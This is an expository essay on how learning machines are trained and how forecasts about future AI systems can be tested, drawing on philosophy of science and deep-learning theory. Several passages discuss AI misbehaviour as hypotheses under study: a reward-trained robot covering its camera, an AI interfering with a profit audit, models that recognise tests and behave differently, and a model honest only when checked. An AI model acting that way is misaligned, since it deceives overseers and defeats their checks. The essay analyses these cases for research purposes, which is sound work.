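# Predicting the Behaviour of Learning Machines, and Testing Forecasts about AI Systems Not Yet Built

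## What it means to test a claim about a machine that does not exist yet

A learning machine, such as the language model behind a chat assistant, is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Because nobody wrote the rules, nobody can tell from the design what the system will do in a new situation. Researchers have therefore looked for theories that would predict its behaviour from the mathematics of training, the training data, or the computations inside the trained system.

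Much of the argument about artificial intelligence (AI) adds a second difficulty, because it concerns systems more capable than any that exist, and nobody can experiment on them yet. The question of what could count as a test of a claim about such a system belongs partly to machine learning and partly to the philosophy of science, where it is an old one.

### How training works

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a learning system into four parts. The first is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The second is a dataset of examples, typically inputs paired with the outputs the network should give, called targets. The third is the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets and which training reduces. The fourth is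 a learning rule, usually some form of gradient descent, which calculates for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

A network with a single parameter can illustrate how training works. Suppose it multiplies its input by θ, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the target 6. If θ starts at 1, the output is 2, and the loss (here the squared difference between output and target) is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so raising θ reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.05, θ moves to 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes θ to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring θ closer to 3. Large models are trained the same way, but with billions of parameters. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the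 target is the next word or piece of a word. Developers usually add later stages of training that reward answers approved by people or automatic checks.

Generalisation is what a trained model does on inputs it was not trained on. The toy network, given 10, returns 30. The rule "add 4" fits the same training example but would return 14, so the example alone did not determine the network's answer. When new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, developers can measure generalisation by testing the model on examples held back from training. This measurement is much less informative under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or situations a model was trained on and those it later meets. Claims about future AI nearly always involve such a shift. The system will have options that nobody offered it in training, and it will work among people who may have come to rely on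 it.

Simon and colleagues point out that experimenters can record every parameter of a learning machine and every change to it, which few sciences can match. They say prediction is still hard because enormous numbers of variables interact nonlinearly, so someone can know the update rule exactly without knowing where it leads.

### Three things a theory could be a theory of

"A theory of what the machine learns" can mean three things, and people in this debate switch between them. It can be a theory of the training process, covering how fast the loss falls and how that depends on network size or step size. It can be a theory of the function learned, which is the full rule the network computes from inputs to outputs, including inputs nobody has tried. Or it can be a theory of the goals acquired. A system has a goal, in the sense that matters for prediction, if it steers towards the same outcome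 from many starting points, so that an observer who knows the outcome can predict its behaviour in new circumstances.

Simon and colleagues draw a similar line when they compare the study of deep learning to physics, biology and psychology. The counterpart of physics is learning mechanics, their proposed name for a mathematical theory of training that makes quantitative predictions about averages. The counterpart of biology is mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a trained network to identify the algorithm it runs. The counterpart of psychology is the study of capabilities, personality and goals, and they place learning mechanics farthest from it. Most of the forecasts that worry people are about goals, but most of the precise mathematics describes training. A theory of training could forecast next month's loss to within one per cent without predicting whether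 the finished model will deceive a user.

### Carrying a result across the gap

A claim about a future system can be tested now if it follows from a theory that also makes predictions about existing systems. For example, someone might hold that systems trained by reward come to pursue whatever produced the reward, even where that differs from what the designers meant. This theory implies that a simulated cleaning robot, rewarded when a camera sees a clean floor, will cover the camera if it gets the means, which an experimenter can test now. It also implies that a future system that runs a company and is rewarded for audited profit will interfere with the audit if it can.

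The robot result is evidence about the company only if there is reason to think the same theory holds for both. That has to be argued separately, and it is usually what people disagree about. A critic can accept the robot result but reply that a more capable system would understand what its designers wanted and act on that. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, repeat a warning from philosophers that even a detailed understanding of current AI cannot establish with certainty what a future artificial general intelligence will be like. They add that much of the dispute depends on assumptions about how technology changes over time, which technical expertise does not settle. Both points seem right, though evidence can support a forecast without making it certain. A theory tested on many kinds of system, over a wide range of capability, gives better grounds for predicting how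 a more capable system will behave than a theory tested on one kind.

### Falsifiable claims, and three reasons for calling a claim untestable

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) proposed falsifiability as the mark that separates science from non-science. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, his model was Einstein's theory of relativity, which implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun. Physicists of the day had little reason to expect this, and the 1919 eclipse observations would have counted against the theory if they had not shown the predicted bending. Popper contrasted this with the psychoanalysis of Freud and Adler, writing that "there was no conceivable human behaviour which could contradict them". He also asked scientists to agree beforehand on which observations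 would count as a refutation. He thought unfalsifiable ideas could still have value, and they may also be true.

Falsifiability is a strict standard for forecasts. The forecast "Some AI system will one day deceive its developers on a grand scale" has no date or conditions, so no amount of good behaviour can contradict it. A weaker standard, testability, is often more useful. A claim is testable when some possible observation would be clearly more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The deception forecast could be testable even though it cannot be falsified.

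People who call a claim untestable may mean that no test is possible in principle, because the claim fits every observation anyone could make. Such a claim can be made testable by adding a date, a condition or something that it forbids. They may mean instead that no test is possible yet, as with the bending of starlight before astronomers had a suitable eclipse. Philosophers draw the same line when they separate questions that present evidence leaves open from questions that all possible evidence would leave open. Or they may mean only that nobody has derived a test. In the 1840s astronomers had Newton's laws, good telescopes and a puzzling orbit for Uranus, but they did not know where to look for an unseen planet that would explain the orbit until John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier calculated its position. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's argument,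 in which he dismisses forecasts of AI catastrophe as unfalsifiable speculation. It matters which of the three he means, because a missing derivation is a failing of the theorist that someone else can fix.

### How far an observation should move an opinion

How good a test is depends as much on the rival theory as on the favoured one. The likelihood ratio reflects both, because it is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

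Suppose someone gives the reward theory odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent, against a rival theory that the robot's lapses are random errors that more training removes. A weak test is to check whether the robot ever does something its designers did not intend. The probability of that is 0.9 under the reward theory and 0.8 under the rival, since random errors are unintended too. A sharp test is to check whether the robot covers the camera and keeps doing so after more training of the same kind. Suppose the probabilities for this test are 0.9 under the reward theory and 0.1 under the rival.

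| Test and outcome | Probability under the theory | Probability under the rival | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, observation occurs | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 1.125 to 4 (22%) |
| Weak, observation fails to occur | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 to 8 (11%) |
| Sharp, observation occurs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 to 4 (69%) |
| Sharp, observation fails to occur | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 to 36 (3%) |

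The theory correctly predicted the weak observation with 90 per cent confidence, but this success hardly changed the odds on the theory. It would take nineteen independent successes of that sort to match one success in the sharp test. A list of confirmed predictions therefore means little until it is compared with what the rival theory would have predicted.

The same arithmetic shows why extending the claim to future systems requires separate evidence. One theory is that the effect holds at every level of capability. Another is that it holds only in systems too weak to grasp what their designers meant. The camera-covering robot has a probability of 0.9 under both theories, so the ratio is exactly 1, and observing a thousand more weak robots would not favour either theory. Testing a series of increasingly capable systems might, because the theories predict different results for the more capable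 ones.

### Auxiliary assumptions

Failed predictions are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher writing in the early twentieth century, argued that a hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If the prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be wrong instead of the hypothesis. Duhem wrote that a failed experiment shows there is an error somewhere, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and it is now called the Duhem–Quine thesis.

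Two episodes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* show how hard the choice can be. When the orbit of Uranus didn't match the predictions of Newton's mechanics, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. That led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit didn't match either, they again proposed a new planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein later explained the orbit. Astronomers could not have known beforehand, from the logic of the two cases, which proposal would succeed.

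Tests of AI systems rely on the auxiliary assumption that a model behaves under test as it will in use, which is already in doubt. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release about an international scientific review, reports that some models can now tell the two situations apart and change their behaviour accordingly. So if a theory predicts misbehaviour and the model behaves well, a defender of the theory can answer that the model recognised the test. That answer may be correct, or it may be a false assumption that protects a mistaken theory, like the planet Vulcan, which astronomers proposed to reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory of gravity.

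Imre Lakatos, who drew on Popper's ideas but disputed some of them, offered a way to judge such answers over time. He described science as a contest between research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its supporters keep and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust as a normal part of research. A programme is progressive if each adjustment predicts something new and unexpected, and more so if observations confirm the prediction. It is in decline if the adjustments only accommodate contrary evidence. A defender who says that the model recognised the test makes a new prediction, that misbehaviour will become more common as testers make the test harder to distinguish from real use. If testers do that and find no increase, the result counts against the theory.

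### Why advance prediction often counts for more

By Lakatos's standard, a prediction stated before the result was known counts for more than an explanation fitted afterwards. Leibniz, Huygens and Popper all held some version of this view, as Maher (1988) notes in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, but the question is not settled. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were well suited to impress the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed before seeing the data usually has other grounds behind it, and that those grounds support it, not the timing of the prediction.

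Maher makes the case for prediction with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all hundred flips before the first one, and the first 99 prove right. Both now have the same theory and the same evidence for it, yet almost anyone would trust the second person about the hundredth flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person is far more likely to have a reliable method. On this account, the timing matters as a sign of that method. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* goes further and denies that Maher has found any scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

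Other reasons for the preference also concern what hindsight allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the worry that a theorist who already knows the answer will fudge the theory to fit it, without noticing how strained the theory has become. It also describes overfitting, where a theory matches the accidents of noisy data and so does worse on new cases. John Worrall's version concerns free parameters, the numbers that a theory leaves open. A formula with three adjustable constants can often pass through three data points whatever they are, so fitting them is little evidence that the formula has the right shape, and the fourth point is the first real test.

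Deborah Mayo, however, gives an example in which hindsight does no harm. If someone calculates a class's average test score from the list of scores, the claim about the average is as secure as a claim can be, even though it was built from the data. Her criterion is severity. A test of a claim is severe if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. That seems the better principle, and it explains why dated predictions matter so much for theories about the goals of AI systems. These theories are so open to interpretation that a writer can usually find a reading that fits last month's result, and outsiders have few ways to check how many readings the writer tried first.

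### Popper on predicting future knowledge

Popper also had an argument against forecasting history, and it seems an obvious objection to forecasts about AI. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces it from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, that there can be no scientific theory of historical development on which to base such predictions, and that the attempt to build one, which he called historicism, fails.

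He also warned that a trend, unlike a universal law, depends on conditions that may lapse. Fisher and Severini give the example of the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration", and later expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Popper's argument is strongest against forecasts of what a discovery will be, because anyone who can state the discovery has already made it. Somebody can forecast that engineers will build a machine with a given ability without knowing how they will do it, much as investors forecast cheaper batteries. But how the machine will behave may well depend on how they build it, so Popper's argument is a serious objection to forecasts of its behaviour.

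Popper explicitly accepted conditional forecasts. Scientific predictions mostly take the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Unconditional predictions that Y will happen are safe only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, as the solar system very nearly is. AI development has none of these properties. The forecast "if developers train a system by this method, it will tend to behave in that way" does not require predicting which method they will choose, and experimenters can start testing it on existing systems.

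Forecasts of limits also remain possible. Popper liked to restate laws of nature as prohibitions. For example, the conservation of energy becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine." This prohibition covers every future design, including those that depend on discoveries nobody has made. It can be wrong only if the law is wrong, which later knowledge might show. A comparable prohibition for learning machines would have to come from mathematics.

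## What mathematics predicts about a learning machine

Some impossibility theorems in mathematics apply to every future learning machine. They limit what can be predicted about such a machine but don't rule out prediction altogether, although writers on AI sometimes cite them as proof that nobody can predict what it will do. A smaller set of positive results predicts particular features of trained networks, in some cases very accurately, but only under conditions that real systems partly meet.

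### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published versions of the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no method of learning beats any other on average over all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who eats oatmeal three days running and guesses each morning, from the earlier days alone, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods, where a method is any rule that turns the record so far into a guess. Every method guesses right three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three, and never in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is therefore right half the time, so guessing that each day will be like the one before does no better than guessing that it will be the opposite.

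The result depends on giving all eight histories equal weight. That amounts to supposing that a fair coin decides each breakfast, and past tosses of a fair coin carry no information about the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that equal weighting in effect assumes that learning is impossible, and that nothing motivates this assumption. They accept the weaker conclusion that any rule working from data alone must have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others. Many standard methods use both data and a class of candidate functions that the user chooses. Theorists can then prove that a method does well relative to that class. For instance, they can show why it makes sense to pick the candidate with the fewest training errors instead of the one with the most, even though the two policies do equally well on average when every world has equal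 weight.

### Many functions fit the same data

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a related difficulty that does not depend on averaging over worlds. As *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains, he defined "grue" as green before some time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses predict different colours for the next emerald after t. Any finite set of data fits hypotheses that make different predictions about new cases, just as infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points.

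*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses Goodman's argument that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language. Suppose a language has "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t and green after) as basic words. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards", and our hypothesis would seem contrived to them. Goodman concluded that people favour "green" only because the word is entrenched in their practices, which could be an accident of history.

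Goodman's riddle is easier to work with in the case of a learning machine. The architecture, initial parameters and learning rule together play the role that language plays in the riddle, because they determine which functions training reaches easily, and experimenters can measure that. The function that training reaches most easily may not be the one the designers wanted. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) describes an employer who trains a hiring model on twenty years of résumés from a workplace biased against women. A rule that favours applicants who resemble past recruits is simple and fits those records well, but it preserves the bias.

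### What no program can decide

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never emails a password". Given any program P, they could write a new program that runs P in isolation and emails a password if P stops. The new program has the property exactly when P runs forever, so the checker could be used to decide whether P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. By the same reasoning, even if designers could write their intentions as a computable test that each output passes or fails,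 no program could decide for every possible AI system whether its outputs would always pass.

An engineer, however, has to verify only one system and can choose a design that makes verification possible. Intel recalled a processor in 1994 because its division circuit gave wrong answers. No tester could have tried every pair of numbers, but engineers can prove from a circuit's design that it divides correctly. The compiler for the programming language Rust prevents a large class of memory errors in ordinary code by rejecting any program it cannot show to be free of them, including some programs that have no such errors.

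Rice's theorem does not apply to a language model producing its next word, because the model performs a fixed number of operations on one of finitely many inputs. Two serious obstacles to verifying its behaviour remain, and neither depends on the theorem. In principle somebody could check every input, but with 50,000 word pieces there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 pieces, so in practice nobody will. A proof would avoid checking each prompt, but it would need an exact statement of what "does not deceive" means for a string of text.

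### Arvan's argument that testing cannot work

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan uses Goodman's riddle to argue against the whole project of making AI systems reliably safe. In his account, a large language model has so many parameters, and people can put it in so many situations, that the number of functions it might have learned is effectively infinite. Tests cover a tiny subset of those situations, and none has covered a model that holds power over humanity, because no model has ever held it.

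His example in Scientific American compares the function "tell humans the truth" with the function of telling the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lying. Both fit all the evidence available before that date, so he concludes that no research could have established which one a model had learned. (The date has passed, but a defender of the argument can choose a later one.) He applies the same reasoning to mechanistic interpretability, because researchers who look inside a network also generalise from limited observations. In the academic version of the argument he goes further, claiming that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment because the misaligned functions that fit the evidence vastly outnumber the aligned ones.

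Arvan is right that a finite set of tests cannot give certainty about untested conditions, and nobody can safely test how an AI system behaves when it holds power over humanity. But the step from "more numerous" to "more probable" is weak, because it requires each function to count equally, the same assumption that makes learning impossible in the oatmeal example. On that assumption, nobody could expect the next emerald to be green or a bridge to hold tomorrow. Arvan's own remedy is to deter and correct AI systems as societies do people, through police, military and social practices. The assumption would undermine this remedy too, because deterrence relies on predicting from past behaviour how a system will respond to incentives.

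### Why real learners generalise

The equal-weight assumption is also false of the data that people use. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a very short program prints them. Most strings have no such short program, and at most one in 524,288 random strings of bits can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

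They derive their own no-free-lunch theorem from this. If a dataset is large enough and its labels are random, almost certainly no classifier of bounded size can do appreciably better than guessing. With a million random yes-or-no labels, for example, a classifier that takes 1,000 bits to write down can save only about a thousandth of a bit per label. But when they used trained networks to compress real datasets, the data compressed well enough to rule out random labelling with extremely high confidence.

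They then looked for a matching bias in the learners. They reshaped tables of data about advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, produced number sequences with short descriptions far more often than complicated ones, and this tendency was stronger in larger versions. Untrained language models with random parameters showed the same tendency, so it cannot come only from the training text.

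A bias towards simple functions supports a guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, a function that takes K bits to describe and that a learner has fitted to n examples satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For K = 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.059, so the network's error rate on new inputs will almost certainly be no more than 6 percentage points above its training error rate. But this guarantee applies only when the new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, and Arvan is worried about inputs from other sources.

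For those inputs, the forecaster has no theorem and must rely on the bias itself. The bias counts against "lie from midnight on 1 January", since an arbitrary date makes a function longer to describe. It counts much less against "tell the truth whenever somebody might check", which needs no arbitrary date and may be nearly as simple as honesty. A system with goals of its own would also have a reason to follow that rule. Whether training favours such a rule depends on the particular learner and data, and the impossibility theorems are not evidence either way.

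### Deep linear networks

To find out which functions training favours, theorists began with networks simple enough to solve. One of these, the deep linear network, is a neural network without the nonlinear steps, so it only multiplies its input by one table of numbers after another. Training it is still a nonlinear problem, because the tables multiply each other.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the two-layer case in 2014. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the initial parameters line up with the structure of the task. The task then splits into independent components, each with a singular value s that measures how strongly the component links inputs to targets. When a network learns the properties of living things from their names, for example, the division between plants and animals has a large s because it accounts for many properties, while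 the difference between a robin and a canary has a small s.

Within one component, the two layers multiply the input by a and then by b. The network's strength on the component is u = ab, and the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the step size. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start equal they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

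τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Separating the variables and integrating gives

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)),

where u₀ is the starting strength. The component reaches half its full strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1), which is sooner for larger s.

If two components have s = 3 and s = 1 and both start from u = 0.001, the strong one is half learned at about 1.33τ, when the weak one has reached only 1.4 per cent of its full strength. The weak one is half learned at about 3.45τ. Depth causes this delay. In a single-layer network the equation is τ du/dt = s − u, and both components, starting near zero, are half learned at about 0.69τ.

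Anyone can compute the singular values from the data before training starts, so this prediction can be made in advance. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary nonlinear networks behave similarly, often learning simpler functions before more complex ones, and that smaller initial parameters, greater depth and noisier training all strengthen the effect. A theorist can therefore predict which parts of a task a network will have learned if training stops early. If training runs long enough, the linear network learns every component in the data, and the order has much less effect on the final network.

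### Very wide networks

A different simplification keeps the nonlinear steps but makes each layer extremely wide. Thousands of parameters then contribute to every output, so each needs to move only slightly for the output to change a great deal. If θ₀ stands for the initial parameters, the network stays close to a straight-line approximation throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀),

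where g(x) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each parameter at the start. Theorists call such networks "lazy", because their internal workings hardly change.

The final answers of a lazy network follow from a short calculation. With a squared loss, gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to the sum of g(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) over the training examples, where yᵢ is the target for input xᵢ. The output at any input x therefore changes at a rate equal to the sum of K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)), where

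K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

This quantity is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a training step on x′ shifts the output at x, and in a lazy network it stays fixed. Let **K** be the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. The training errors then decay as e^(−**K**t), and at the end of training

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ **K**⁻¹(y − f₀),

where f₀(x) is the initial output at x, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, y lists the targets, and f₀ lists the initial outputs on the training inputs. Statisticians had long used this formula under the name of kernel regression. It gives the trained network's answer to any input without anyone training the network.

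The one-parameter network from the previous section, which multiplies its input by θ, has the kernel K(x, x′) = xx′. The network started at θ = 1 and trained on one example, with input 2 and target 6. For the input 10, the formula gives 10 + (20/4)(6 − 2) = 30, the answer that gradient descent approached step by step.

Several groups have since derived the average test error. They break the target function into patterns, each with an eigenvalue q that measures how easily a network with that kernel learns it. With n noiseless examples, the network learns a share q/(q + κ) of each pattern, where κ is the number that makes the shares add up to n. Suppose the kernel has 10 strong patterns with q = 1 and 1,000 weak ones with q = 0.01, and the network trains on 100 examples. Then κ = 0.1, and the network learns 91 per cent of each strong pattern and 9 per cent of each weak one. The predicted test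 error is the square of the unlearned share, times a correction for the finite sample, here 1.2. As a fraction of the error from always answering zero, this is about 1 per cent for a target made of strong patterns and about 99 per cent for one made of weak patterns.

Simon and colleagues report that such calculations accurately predict the measured test error of linearised networks, including on realistic data. The predictions fail for ordinary networks, which often need fewer examples than the theory predicts because they learn features, that is, their internal responses adapt to the data. Still, some evidence suggests that language models stay nearly linear during fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts a finished model to a new task.

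In one experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a single number set before training determined which regime a network entered and what kind of solution it found. The experimenters trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three, and multiplied the larger network's output by a fixed number. When that number was 30, the loss fell while the internal weights hardly moved. When it was 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used.

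### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The most useful result of this theory concerns the learning rate, the size of each training step. Too small a rate wastes computation, and too large a rate makes training unstable. Finding the best rate for a very large model by trial and error would take too much computation. Developers also can't simply reuse the best rate from a narrower network, because under the usual conventions the best rate falls as the network gets wider.

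Greg Yang and colleagues asked how each setting should change with width for a network to keep learning features as its width goes to infinity. In a layer with ten times as many inputs, ten times as many small changes add up in each output, so a step that suited the narrow network is too large for the wide one. Their answer, the maximal update parameterisation, rescales the initial parameters and the learning rates to compensate. With the Adam optimiser, which most developers of language models use in some form, the learning rate for a hidden layer is inversely proportional to its width. If 0.01 is best at width 256, the rule gives about 0.0003 at width 8,192. With this rescaling built in, the best base setting stays nearly constant across widths, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a larger one.

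In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then used them to train one with 6.7 billion, more than 160 times larger. The larger model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used about 7 per cent as much computation as one full training run. This tested the rule for carrying settings across scale, because a wrong rule would have produced a visibly worse model.

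The success is partly unexplained. Simon and colleagues point out that the theory describes the limit of infinite width, while the width of practical models is far smaller than the size of their datasets, and the limit alone does not explain why the best settings stabilise so early. Critics add that engineers could have found the scaling rule by experiment or with a much simpler toy model. The theory predicts only a good setting for training, and two models that share that setting can behave completely differently.

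### Predicting which images a diffusion model makes

Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli attempted something closer to a prediction of behaviour. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that its developers have added to images. It then generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. Given a finite set of training images, the mathematically ideal way to remove noise leads back to one of those images, so a model that learned perfectly would only copy. It is therefore puzzling that diffusion models produce anything new.

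Kamb and Ganguli argued that convolutional networks fall short of the ideal because each part of the output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the image, and because the network applies the same rule at every position. They derived an explicit formula for the best noise remover that respects both restrictions. For each pixel, the formula compares the noisy neighbourhood with every patch of the same size in the training images, weights each patch by the probability that added noise would turn it into that neighbourhood, and moves the pixel towards the weighted average.

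An example with single numbers instead of patches shows how the weighting works. Suppose the noisy value is 0.8, the training values are 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The weights are 0.23 for the value 0 and 0.77 for the value 1, so the estimate is 0.77. Different regions of a picture can end up matching patches from different training images, producing a new image that is a mosaic of those patches.

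The formula needs the training images and the size of the neighbourhood but no trained network. Kamb and Ganguli gave it the same starting noise as trained networks and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. They measured the match by r², the share of the variation between pixels that the prediction accounts for. The median r² was about 0.9 or higher for purely convolutional networks on small standard image sets, and about 0.75 for a network that also used attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image influence each other.

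This predicts the individual outputs of the learned function from the data and the architecture, which goes well beyond forecasting a loss. Simon and colleagues mention that diffusion models with quite different architectures, including transformers, produced nearly identical images from the same noise, which suggests that the result may not depend on fine details of design. But the images in Kamb and Ganguli's test were small, and the fit was worst for the network with attention, which is central to modern language models.

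### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors made the most ambitious claim for this work in a 2026 paper titled "There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning". Several of them, including Kamb, produced results that the paper cites, and it reads as a case for a research programme. The paper groups its evidence under five headings.

| Line of evidence | What theorists have found | What they have not explained |
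|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | Exact solutions for deep linear and lazy networks | Networks that are nonlinear in both data and parameters, except in special cases |
| Simplifying limits | Infinitely wide networks can be lazy or learn features | Whether practical networks are good approximations to infinite ones |
| Empirical laws | Test loss falls as a power law with size, data and computation | Why the exponents have the values they do |
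| Understanding of training settings | Learning rates carry over from small models to large ones | Why this works at practical widths |
| Universal phenomena | Different networks often develop similar internal representations | How far the similarity extends, since the answer depends on how researchers measure it |

One of their empirical laws can be derived in a few lines. On a loss surface with curvature h, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh at each step. If h exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. The toy network above has a curvature of 8, so it would become unstable at any step size over 0.25. In large networks the curvature changes during training. When experimenters trained three architectures on a standard image set at several step sizes, the sharpest curvature rose to about 2/η each time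 and then hovered there. Theorists can now explain why it stops rising, and their predictions of the parameters' path closely match experiment, but they do not yet have a quantitative account of why it rises.

Simon and colleagues want to predict average behaviour accurately rather than guarantee worst-case behaviour. That is a sensible aim for a young science, but the worst case is often what matters for safety. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 on ordinary text and a loss of 10 on one prompt in a million, where it does something disastrous. Its average loss is 2.000008. A theory could predict that average to five significant figures without predicting the disaster.

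The scaling laws in the table are fitted formulas, and Simon and colleagues consider predicting their exponents from first principles a decisive test for any theory meant to explain them. They report that no existing framework passes this test robustly in realistic settings, though recent work has made some progress. They place learning mechanics farthest from a model's goals and personality, and accept that on its own it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They point out that nobody can write down a mathematical function that distinguishes dogs from cats in a photograph, which is why engineers turned to learning. A function that distinguishes honest from dishonest conduct would presumably be harder to write down.

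The title of Simon and colleagues' paper is another undated forecast, but they also make firmer commitments. They list ten open problems, including the exponents, that they expect a theory of this kind to solve within a decade. Many theorists believe that finite networks are just rough approximations to infinite ones, and Simon and colleagues say this belief would be falsified if someone showed that finite size brings a general benefit that no other method can supply.

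Critics of the paper have found its argument that some theory will exist more convincing than its argument that the theory will be useful. They say the theory has so far mainly explained phenomena that experimenters had already found, rather than predicting them in advance. That is too harsh on Kamb and Ganguli's formula and the learning-rate rule, but fair to much of the rest. Critics also object that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm inside any particular network, so even complete success would not produce a theory of deep learning.

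Some theorists respond to these difficulties by looking for the missing theory in the data. The learning process alone cannot explain generalisation, because networks can fit random labels perfectly and then generalise no better than chance. But an explanation must also account for the learner, since a system that cannot learn gains nothing from any dataset. Simon and colleagues think we need both a theory of the data and a theory of the learning process, as the no-free-lunch theorem also implies.

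### Singular learning theory

A rival programme starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters compute exactly the same function. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe built singular learning theory to deal with such models, for which standard statistical formulas fail. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which measures how quickly the region of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed loss decreases.

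Suppose a model has two parameters, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a disc that covers about 0.008 per cent of the square of possible settings. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second parameter has no effect, and the settings below the same threshold form a strip that covers 1 per cent of the square, about 127 times as much. The learning coefficient is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A solution with a low coefficient occupies a large share of the possible settings, and is simple in this sense.

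The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the parameters by how well it explains the data. After n examples such a learner favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the solution's average loss. Suppose one solution has a loss lower by 0.001 than another but a learning coefficient higher by 10. The learner favours the simpler solution until about 117,000 examples and the more accurate one after that. Researchers who apply the theory to neural networks expect training to go through a sequence of such switches, and they hope to find a change in the network's internal structure behind each one.

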